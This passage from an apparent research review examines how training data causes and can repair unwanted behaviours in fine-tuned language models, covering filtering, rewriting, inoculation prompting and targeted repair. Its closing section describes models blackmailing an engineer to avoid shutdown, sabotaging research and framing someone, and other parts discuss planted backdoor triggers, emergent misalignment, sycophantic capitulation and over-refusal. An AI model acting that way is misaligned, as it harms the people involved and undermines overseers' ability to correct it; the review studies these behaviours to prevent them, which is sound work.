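where $x$ is now a training prompt, $y$ is its training response and $y'$ is the response the model would have written itself. An example gets a high score if its response shows more of the trait than the model's own would. Leaving out the second term saves the time needed to generate $y'$, but then a response can score highly even if the model already writes that way and has little to learn from it. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the difference and 57 with the shortest version.

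Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained unpleasant opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less evil in every case, and the full method worked best. The shortest version sometimes failed on the maths mistakes, which on the surface have little in common with an evil character.

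They also tried a real dataset, OASST1, made up of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised a score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and an "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. With only the 5% of examples that the shortest method rated safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. This is a good result for a filter that needs very little compute. However, the evil score was low to begin with and tended to rise with the amount of data, so some of the reduction could come from training on fewer examples.

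### Filtering a broad training set

Rosser and Lee then applied their methods to the kind of dataset that turns a base model into an assistant. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from the official SFT data and chose seven behaviours that became more common:

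- using bold text and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning towards liberal political views;
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

For each behaviour, the researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and tested it on 100 questions. Refusal became clearly less common than after random removal. The other behaviours mostly showed no such drop, whichever method was used to choose the examples. Choosing them with a probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on everything else.

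Removing 2,500 examples did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. This result is especially surprising because only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the full dataset, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the removed examples could have included all of them.

The judge may have failed because it was told to ignore the topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference or a reluctance to disagree. Those might encourage a model to validate feelings, but they have little to do with bold text. However, the same instructions worked on the finance data, and they don't explain why probes and influence functions also failed.

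When Rosser and Lee trained the model on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems, it still became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides. It also used bold text and validated feelings, but these effects were weaker. If coding problems alone can produce a political leaning, removing political examples can't be expected to prevent it.

Refusal was again the exception, since training on code alone did not increase it. When Rosser and Lee added the examples that the judge and probe had linked most strongly to refusal, it appeared. This is better evidence than removal alone, because it shows that those examples can produce refusal in a model that would otherwise lack it.

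They also tried changing the data instead of removing it, by deleting the asterisks that mark bold text from the training examples. The resulting model used bold just as often. This result is less certain than the others, because a reader who attempted a quick replication with an AI model's help reported that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it. The reader also found that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of answers when given the usual chat format, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The replication used different questions, and the reader warned that it could be wrong in subtle ways. But if the higher figure is right, fine-tuning increased the model's use of bold much less than it seemed to.

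### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee explain this by distinguishing behaviours that fine-tuning teaches from those it only elicits. A model learns a taught behaviour from examples of it. An elicited behaviour is already part of how the model acts when it plays an assistant, and fine-tuning makes it more common by making the model play an assistant more reliably.

The mid-trained model gave a usable, assistant-like answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. If 80% of usable answers presented both sides of an issue and unusable ones never did, this increase would raise the behaviour from about 12% to 39% of all responses, even if no fine-tuning example presented both sides. Any data that produced as many usable answers, including coding problems, would have the same effect.

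Two tests support this account. In the first, Rosser and Lee either started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" or counted only its usable answers. For some behaviours, this removed the difference between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models. A clear difference remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that coding problems had produced least. In the second test, they cut off responses from the official fine-tuned OLMo 3 just before the behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model usually showed the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

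Both behaviours seem to come from the training data, but only refusal was easy to filter out. A learned behaviour can be hard to remove if many examples contribute to it, or if a few examples missed by the filter are enough to teach it.

OLMo's mid-training data also included Tülu 3, an older collection that supplied part of the SFT data. Filtering the SFT data may therefore have removed examples the model had already learned from. To check, Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment for two behaviours, starting from a model without mid-training and training it for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But models that showed less of a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so part of the improvement may come from a loss of general ability.

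Their experiment was a small version of real fine-tuning, in which they trained a LoRA on a 1% sample. Their model gives usable answers half as often as the official OLMo 3, which does so 98% of the time. With 100 questions per behaviour, a difference of up to about 14 points between two models near 50% could be due to chance, so a filter with a modest effect might look no better than random. The results also don't apply to filtering pretraining data, as Rosser and Lee agree.

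Other researchers who discussed the work thought the causes might be spread through the text. One version of this idea is that many small features of the data suggest a particular kind of assistant, and the model adopts that assistant's other preferences. A filter that looks for the behaviour would not find those features. Rosser and Lee suggested that such cues may be subtle but still meaningful, so an expert might notice them in every document. Earlier work reviewed in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) shows that such effects can survive paraphrasing, with one model's attitudes still passing to another through ordinary instruction data.

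### Why a different response works better than none

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) separates the effect of removing examples from the effect of replacing them. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. In one run, a finished Gemini model wrote the responses, and in another, the responses were OLMo's originals, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

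The model trained on Gemini's responses often produced text doubting that the year was 2026, and sometimes used blackmail in an artificial test scenario. The model trained on the other responses did both much less. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused most of the difference.

The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date. Dropping them from the Gemini set had almost no effect on the doubts about the year. Keeping the prompts but switching to the other models' responses removed the doubts. The same pattern held for blackmail and the 540 role-playing prompts.

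Removing an example only stops that example from reinforcing the unwanted behaviour. The remaining responses, which come from the same source and probably have milder versions of the same habits, still determine how the model answers prompts about dates. Replacing the response trains the model away from the behaviour on exactly the prompts where it would appear.

This also explains why accurate attribution scores may not help remove a behaviour. The scores usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. If a behaviour depends on a handful of examples, removing them will stop it, but if any large enough part of the dataset can produce it, removing a small part changes nothing. Blackmail was closer to the second case. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased it. A third behaviour, expressing distress when repeatedly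 told it was wrong, didn't depend much on which model wrote the responses. The researchers call these results preliminary.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Luo behind RobustFT) compared deletion with rewriting more systematically. The researchers used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the SFT data for four models, and tested how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the behaviour in whichever direction the researchers wanted, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

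They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo 2 7B. The table shows results for the examples with the highest influence scores, with results for randomly chosen examples in brackets. HarmBench and WildJailbreak test resistance to harmful requests, and a higher score is better.

| Change to the data | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Delete | 82.5 (80.6) | 78.4 (76.3) |
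| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9 (84.4) | 88.0 (79.5) |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6 (63.1) | 33.4 (34.6) |

The choice of examples clearly mattered in some comparisons but not all. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did nearly as much damage as rewriting the chosen ones. Rewriting examples as refusals lowered the score from 51.6 to 25.2 on XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to the model refusing too much, but rewriting examples to comply left the score just as low, so the drop is hard to interpret.

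### Preference data

Filtering has worked well on one set of preference pairs used for DPO, where the unwanted behaviour was again a failure to refuse. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri found that after DPO, OLMo 2 7B was more likely to comply with certain harmful requests if they came with an instruction about length or format.

To find the cause, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's compliant answers, and averaged the differences over 150 prompts. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the average from the first step scored highest. In many of these pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred response complied and the rejected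 one refused.

| Change before DPO | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Switch the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst source models | 84% |

Switching a pair's labels works better than removing the pair, for the same reason that replacing a response does. If a pair pushes the model towards complying, removing it takes that push away, while switching the labels turns it into a push towards refusing. Switching also caused a small drop in maths performance, which removal did not. Scoring the dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge model. Both alternatives gave smaller reductions than the probe at this size, but they did better than it when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a small number of pairs.

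The same method failed on sycophantic agreement, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect. The data contains no clear examples of the behaviour. The user corrects a fact in only 11 conversations, and the model doesn't give in to a false objection in any of them.

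The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%, and reversing all their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then tried 15 pairs of source models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

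Reversing every label would also teach the model to prefer worse answers, so it isn't a practical remedy. A developer could instead choose source models that differ less in how easily they give in to users. Pairs with responses from a wider range of models increased sycophancy less than half as much. Ordinary SFT on the preferred responses also increased it much less than DPO did, which makes sense if the behaviour comes from the contrast between the two source models.

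Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of work, reports in *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) that it can predict before training which behaviours DPO will strengthen, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. To test the method, its researchers added mentions of goblins to some training responses, which led the model to mention goblins in about half of its answers. The method found and removed the effect. It was less successful with faults already in OLMo 3's preference data, where it only partly prevented the model from inventing web links and from flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions.

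Using general tests, they found little change in sycophancy after training on this dataset, whereas Blank and colleagues found a large increase using a test based on user objections. The two groups trained mostly different models, but the choice of test may matter as much. A developer can't trace a behaviour to the training examples behind it if the test doesn't elicit it.

### Keeping the data but changing the prompt

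If nobody can identify the bad examples, it may be better to keep them and change what the model learns from them. Two groups published a method for this in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves that instruction out when people use the finished model, and the behaviour should mostly disappear.

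Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches the model both habits. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead told it to use capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish without them.

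They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers on other topics, but the models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. The method is therefore suitable for preventing a behaviour from spreading, but a developer who also wants to prevent the insecure code would need a different instruction or different data.

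Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the bad responses less surprising. If it raises a target token's probability from 0.1 to 0.7, for example, the gradient on that token's logit falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in magnitude. There is then less pressure to change the model in a way that would affect every prompt. In support of this, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no effect. In another test, they used instructions that could bring out a behaviour only if the model had learned a made-up association, and these worked only after it had.

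The developer doesn't need to know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code whose prompts contained a secret trigger. They added the same instruction to every example, telling the model to be evil only if the prompt contained "an unusual token". The trigger then mostly stopped causing misaligned answers, even though the instruction didn't name it. The developer still has to know what kind of behaviour to describe, and instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well.

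The instruction must also bring out the behaviour before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly also prevent more of it after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many such instructions fail to make an ordinary model give bad advice, perhaps because it refuses. Of several wordings tested, asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked best.

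The right prompt can usually still bring out the unwanted behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The share of misaligned answers was 1.2% without any instruction and 48.1% with the original instruction. Less obvious prompts, such as a request for unusual tips, also raised the rate.

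The wording of a prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations on each prompt with its average activations on the training prompts. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, while similarity between the texts had a correlation of 0.67. They chose the model layer with the highest correlation, so 0.89 is probably somewhat too high, but activation similarity had a similar advantage in a larger Qwen model. A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test.

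Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found this on three datasets, including one of obvious lies, and harmless instructions with a similar form also triggered it. Using an invented word in the instruction doesn't solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt containing the word increased misalignment, and saying that the word did not apply often failed to prevent this.

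Fine-tuning on good data afterwards has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers again when asked to format their answers as a Python string. Inoculation prompting left less misalignment when the model being trained had written the bad responses itself, or when the responses included reasoning traces.

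## Does selecting examples help when one behaviour is being repaired?

Behavioural repair starts from the finished model, whereas rewriting the original data means training the model again. A subset of the repair set is good enough if it changes the behaviour nearly as much as the whole set would. For example, if the whole set lowers toxicity from 40% to 20% and the developer accepts a margin of two points, a subset has to lower it to 22% or less. Li and Wang define success by this condition alone. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, also require the model's performance on its original task to stay within a margin.

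When repairing one behaviour, the main reason to select examples is that every extra update may disturb behaviour that needed no repair. Removing bad examples matters less than in general fine-tuning, because a repair set is usually small and already cleaned.

### Four models, five repair methods and half the data

Li and Wang tried to reduce toxic output in four base models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters: GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and Pythia. They used five repair methods:

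- continued training, which trains all the weights on desirable text with the usual next-token loss;
- continued training with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on unrelated text;
- DPO on preference pairs;
- IRepair, which finds the layers most responsible for the unwanted behaviour and trains only those;
- IRepair with the same penalty.

For every combination of model and method, the SAPS paper compares training on all the repair data with training on several different halves of it. Each half was chosen at random, by K-Center, by gradient norm, by stratified sampling over difficulty, or by SAPS, the paper's own selection method.

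SAPS turns each example into a vector with a separate, fixed encoder, shortens the vectors to remove noise, groups them into clusters, and keeps the examples farthest from the centre of each cluster. If a cluster has six examples at distances 1 to 6 from its centre, SAPS keeps those at 4, 5 and 6. Li and Wang call these boundary examples and suggest that they contain rare or ambiguous cases. The name is a little misleading because an example can be far from the centre of a cluster without being near the line between toxic and harmless text. A "soft" version of SAPS draws examples at random within each cluster.

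To measure toxicity, Li and Wang had each model complete 50 prompts known to provoke toxic text and scored the completions with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They measured side effects by perplexity on two standard collections of text. Averaging their toxicity results over the five repair methods gives this table, where lower is better:

| Repair data | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Pythia | Average |
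|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 41.9 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| All | 24.7 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| Half, SAPS | 25.8 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| Half, soft SAPS | 28.1 | 24.8 | 32.6 | 25.4 | 27.7 |
| Half, K-Center | 26.5 | 26.4 | 32.3 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Half, random | 29.3 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 25.1 | 28.4 |
| Half, stratified | 30.8 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 29.3 |
| Half, gradient norm | 30.5 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 26.5 | 29.8 |

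Li and Wang conclude that SAPS gives comparable or better repair with much less data. SAPS beat a random half of the repair set by about three points on average, and did better in 13 of the 20 combinations. But three quarters of the average advantage comes from GPT-2 XL, and on Pythia the random half did better with four of the five repair methods. SAPS did worse than the full repair set in 13 of the 20 combinations.

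### Why DPO seems not to care

The choice of examples strongly affected GPT-2 XL's toxicity under continued training. Final toxicity ranged from 10.8% with K-Center to 27.7% with stratified sampling, with SAPS at 11.3% and random selection at 26.9%. With the penalty added, the range was wider, from 5.3% with SAPS to 36.2% with K-Center. Under DPO, toxicity was between 36% and 41% whichever half of the data was used.

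Li and Wang think the choice of pairs matters less for DPO because it learns from the comparison within each pair. For GPT-2 XL, there is a simpler explanation. None of the DPO runs on half the data reduced toxicity much from its starting level of 44.8%, so their results had little room to differ. Training on all the pairs reduced toxicity to 27.0%.

Pythia is better evidence for their view, because its toxicity fell substantially and the selection method made almost no difference. DPO on half the data cut toxicity from 39.0% to between 19.0% and 19.8%, depending on the half. Training on all the data lowered it to 12.2%, so the amount of training still mattered.

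### Less data, less damage

Keeping half of the data reduced side effects. With continued training on the full repair set, GPT-2 XL's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 28.8 to 44.3. With half of the set, it rose to between 37.4 and 38.8, however the half was chosen. Selecting examples therefore reduced side effects no more than dropping examples at random.

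The smaller dataset may have helped only because it led to shorter training. Training on half the data usually took between half and two thirds as long, so those runs presumably had fewer updates. Stopping the full-data run early might have protected the model equally well. Likewise, the full set's lower toxicity could come from its extra updates rather than its extra examples. Li and Wang didn't compare runs with equal numbers of updates.

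Changing the repair method was more effective than selecting examples. IRepair with the penalty, trained on all the data, lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity to 10.5% and raised its LAMBADA perplexity only to 29.7. Both figures are better than those from continued training on any of the selected halves. A developer worried about side effects should probably try a penalty before a selection method.

### A score that rewards a weak baseline

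Li and Wang's main measure is the repair proximity score, the share of the full set's effect that a subset achieves:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \frac{t_{\text{before}} - t_{\text{subset}}}{t_{\text{before}} - t_{\text{full}}} \times 100\%$$

where each $t$ is a toxicity level. The trouble is the denominator. If training on all the data lowers toxicity from 40% to 38%, and training on a subset lowers it to 34%, the subset scores 300%. It has still left most of the toxicity in place.

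Something like this happened in the study's highest-scoring run. Under continued training with the penalty, using all the data lowered Pythia's toxicity from 39.0% to only 35.9%, while using a random half lowered it to 31.7%, which gives a score of 238%. Li and Wang take this as a sign that very large models can learn enough from a diverse random subset. But a random half under DPO repaired the same model far better, lowering its toxicity to 19.0%, and scored only 74% because DPO with all the data worked so well.

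When GPT-Neo was repaired by continued training with the penalty, the full data set lowered toxicity by eight points. Training on half the data left the model slightly more toxic than before the repair under all six selection methods, so the scores were negative. The scores for GPT-2 XL also depend on the denominator. Li and Wang divide by the effect of the strongest full-data repair in their main results, and by the full-data effect of the same repair method elsewhere. SAPS under continued training with the penalty therefore scores 115% in the main results and 132% elsewhere.

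Their other two composite scores have similar problems. The repair efficiency score divides the RPS by the square root of the fraction of data used, so a subset with a tenth of the data and a third of the full set's effect scores 105, while the full set scores 100. The overall performance score adds the toxicity percentage to the two perplexities, as if one point of each were equally bad. The plain toxicity and perplexity figures, which Li and Wang also report, are more informative than any of the three composite scores.

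### How much of it is noise?

With only fifty prompts, the average falls by 1.6 points if a single completion changes from a toxicity of 0.9 to 0.1. The results also vary widely between repeated runs. For GPT-2 XL under continued training, the standard deviation was 9.6 points with SAPS and 14.6 with stratified sampling.

Li and Wang report "multiple runs" but don't say how many. It was probably five, because their average repair times all end in an even tenth of a second, as averages of five whole numbers do. If so, the 16-point gap between SAPS and random selection in this setting is about three standard errors, and probably real for these 50 prompts. Most of the other gaps are much smaller.

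Li and Wang also tested SAPS with different amounts of data. For GPT-2 XL under continued training with the penalty, toxicity was 5.3% with half of the data, 29.9% with nine tenths and 14.9% with all of it. Luck seems a likelier cause of this pattern than Li and Wang's explanation, which is that performance saturates at half of the data and further examples add redundancy or noise. That would not explain why toxicity fell by half when the last tenth of the examples, the most ordinary ones, was added.

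The most direct test of boundary examples compares subsets of the same size. Continued training lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity to 21.8% when all the examples came from near the cluster centres, and to 11.3% when all were boundary examples. With the penalty added, toxicity was 26.5% and 5.3%, respectively. IRepair without the penalty did best when a quarter of the examples were boundary examples. The pattern was much weaker on Pythia.

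This is the best evidence for SAPS, but one result is puzzling. The random half's result was 26.9%, although a random half should mix central and boundary examples and so fall between 11.3% and 21.8%.

SAPS took at most about ten seconds to choose the examples, while selecting by gradient norm took up to 43 minutes. For one repair of GPT-2 Large, stratified sampling took more than three and a half hours, although the repair took only 75 minutes with all the data. None of the full-data repairs took longer than 90 minutes, so selection can't save much time on models of this size.

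### Choosing safety examples to add

Developers can also try to prevent the fault. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and mixing in a few safety examples limits this effect. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which safety examples work best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

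The pool contains refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary help, such as an answer to a request for a cooking demonstration. In a first test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Pham and colleagues then developed a behaviour-aware method that selects only these refusals, with equal numbers from each category of harm.

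The table shows harm on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over 700 harmful prompts. Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Refusals only, equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
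| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Selection helps here, and the evidence is fairly solid because the random baseline is based on ten trials. The behaviour-aware method also beat random selection in all the smaller tests on four other models. But its advantage is modest. Judging by the random column, 150 selected examples did about as well as 205 random ones would have, and by 500 examples the methods perform almost equally well.

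Extra examples can also be cheap. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues had a language model write about 3,000 refusals for 70 cents. Their better argument for using few safety examples is that models refused more harmless requests as the number of these examples grew.

According to the abstract, adding 0.05% more data reduces harm by up to 41%. That reduction matches a run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. Adding 100 random examples lowered harm by 22%. The 41% also comes from a single run of a related method, which did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100.

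One example may be enough to repair a behaviour. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang behind GRAPE) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful answers, after which it complied with 95.5% of malicious requests. They then trained it for ten epochs on one question about bypassing security checks, answered with a short refusal. Compliance fell to zero, below the original model's 1.5%. The same treatment reduced compliance from 98.5% to 16.4% in a Mistral model and from 98.8% to 10.0% in a Qwen model. When applied after fine-tuning on useful tasks, it lowered scores on those tasks by at most a few tenths of a point.

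Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation method to choose the example from 256 candidates. The recovery alone isn't evidence that the choice mattered, since another refusal might have worked just as well. Their explanation for the recovery is that the gradient updates that restore refusal lie in a few directions, almost opposite to those that removed it.

In the previous section's terms, this repair elicits a behaviour the model already had. We shouldn't expect a single example to teach a model something new. All three models ended up refusing more than they originally did, so it would be worth checking whether they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

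### Tracing the failure before repairing it

Another approach repairs the model using the original training examples that caused the fault. In *Trust, But Attribute*, Shubham, Sharma and colleagues (2025) identify the fine-tuning examples responsible for a model's failures on tests for untruthful, stereotyped and unethical answers. They choose a small, varied subset of these examples, then change the model's weights to undo what it learned from that subset.

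To get variety, the selection method uses a determinantal point process, which favours sets of examples whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. This is 1 when the similarity is 0 and 0.19 when it is 0.9, so the method rarely picks near-duplicates together.

The repair step reuses the mathematics of influence functions. It looks for weights that increase the loss on the chosen examples while staying close to the old model, both in its predictions and in the weights themselves. To a good approximation, the answer is a single step:

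$$\theta \approx \theta_0 + \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{bad}}(\theta_0)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the repair, $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the loss on the chosen examples, and $G$ and $\lambda$ are the curvature and damping terms from before. Suppose the gradient is 1 in each of two directions, the curvature is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The step is about 0.1 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The repair therefore moves the weights mainly in directions that barely affect the model's other predictions.

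This takes seconds because there is no training run. Shubham and colleagues report gains of up to 19% on the measures of trustworthiness, with perplexity at most 1% worse. The later version, *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Fine-Tuned LLMs via Regularized Subset Selection* (2026), reports gains of up to 21%.

These gains are measured against the unrepaired model, so they don't show whether tracing is better than picking training examples at random. The comparison with random selection matters because Rosser and Lee found that, for broad behaviours, removing traced examples was mostly no better than removing random ones. But training against an example is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the two results may be compatible.

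Attribution also needs the original data, which developers of a released model often don't have. Shubham and colleagues skip the tracing in their paper on distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones). They take the repair signal from pairs of good and bad answers and estimate the curvature from substitute text. For small models in the GPT-2 family, this improved the ethics measure by 5% to 9% and the truthfulness measure by 2% to 5%, but worsened perplexity by up to 1.6%.

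The percentages refer to log-odds, so they are a poor guide to how often the model's answers change. If the log-odds of a bad answer over a good one fall by 8%, from 1 to 0.92, the bad answer's probability falls only from 73% to 71.5%, and it is still the more likely of the two.

Finding more of a model's mistakes to train on does not necessarily lead to a much better repair. *VERA* (2026) measures both detection and repair in models that judge other models' answers. Its method picked 300 items from 1,119 to catch the judges' mistakes on safety questions, and it found more of those mistakes than random selection did. Training then used the same number of examples and the same 24 updates for both sets. The random set also produced a substantial recovery, so better detection helped less than one might expect.

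*PRISM* (2026) describes a convenient way to get targets for tracing. The developer runs the same test before and after fine-tuning, keeps the questions on which the behaviour got worse, and pairs the old answer to each question with the new one. Each pair shows the change the developer wants to reverse.

### What carries over from general fine-tuning

Ranking examples by gradient norm worked slightly worse than random selection for repairing a single behaviour. Difficulty scores often did worse than random selection on general data too. Drawing examples at random within clusters did slightly better than plain random selection, which fits the earlier results on coverage.

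The argument for selecting boundary examples is new. In a large mixed pool, a rule that favours unusual examples tends to select garbled text. A curated repair set may be clean enough for its unusual examples to be useful, though nobody seems to have tested this by adding errors to such a set.

The best selection method may be less consistent across models when one behaviour is being repaired. Pandia and colleagues found that the best method depended on the dataset but was the same for different models. Li and Wang kept the task fixed, and the ranking of methods still changed from model to model. With IRepair, K-Center gave GPT-2 Large its lowest toxicity, 11.0% against 24.3% for random selection, but on GPT-2 XL it did worse than random, 27.2% against 19.1%. Some of this variation must be noise, but a developer can't safely assume that the best method for one model will be best for another.

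Selection also makes less sense as the repair set shrinks. In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning needs a minimum number of faulty examples before it repairs anything, and remains unstable well above that number. Their alternative finds the token where a toxic continuation begins, edits the weights to make acceptable tokens more likely there, and undoes the edit if the new continuation is more toxic. A developer with a few dozen examples already has too few, and discarding half of them would probably make the problem worse.

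Li and Wang tested four base models released between 2019 and 2023, not the newest chat models, which have had far more training against toxic output. The study covers one behaviour and compares SAPS with random selection only at half the data, so it is unknown whether SAPS would beat random selection at a tenth of the data.

SAPS beat random selection by 3.5 and 9.3 points on the two GPT-2 models and by 0.5 on GPT-Neo, but did 1.0 point worse on Pythia. Li and Wang suggest that larger models depend less on careful selection, which would mean that selection matters little for today's models. But size doesn't explain the pattern well, because GPT-Neo is smaller than GPT-2 XL. GPT-Neo and Pythia were pretrained on the same collection of text, which could be just as important.

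## Should repair examples resemble the failure?

Examples can repair a behaviour without resembling the failure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first tried to fix a serious fault by recreating the situation in which the model had failed and pairing it with a better response. It then got equally good results from far less data of a quite different kind.

### Examples close to the test

The fault appeared in fictional scenarios where a model works on its own, using tools such as email. In the best-known one, the model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of the repair.

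Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They attribute this to its safety training data, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. In other settings, they think, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one of the sabotage tests, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

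The researchers' first repair set closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. The researchers then sampled the model's responses to these scenarios and kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

A short calculation suggests why the effect was so small. Suppose the model also gave in to temptation in 22% of the training scenarios. The filtered set is then a sample of what the model already writes, with the bad 22% removed. If the model learned to match that set perfectly, its total loss per transcript would fall by an average of $-\ln 0.78$, or about 0.25. That reduction is spread over about 3,000 tokens in an average transcript, so almost all of the training repeats what the model would have written anyway.

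Kutasov and colleagues then generated responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in both datasets, but the new responses discussed the ethics of the choice at more length. Misbehaviour fell to 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the dataset from about 29 million tokens to 85 million.

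They conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. That may be right, but the instruction also moved the responses further from what the model would normally write, which gave the model more to learn. Some of the differences remained when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain them, though their length might.

### When the user has the dilemma

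The most efficient dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", contains only conversations in which a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval.

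| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
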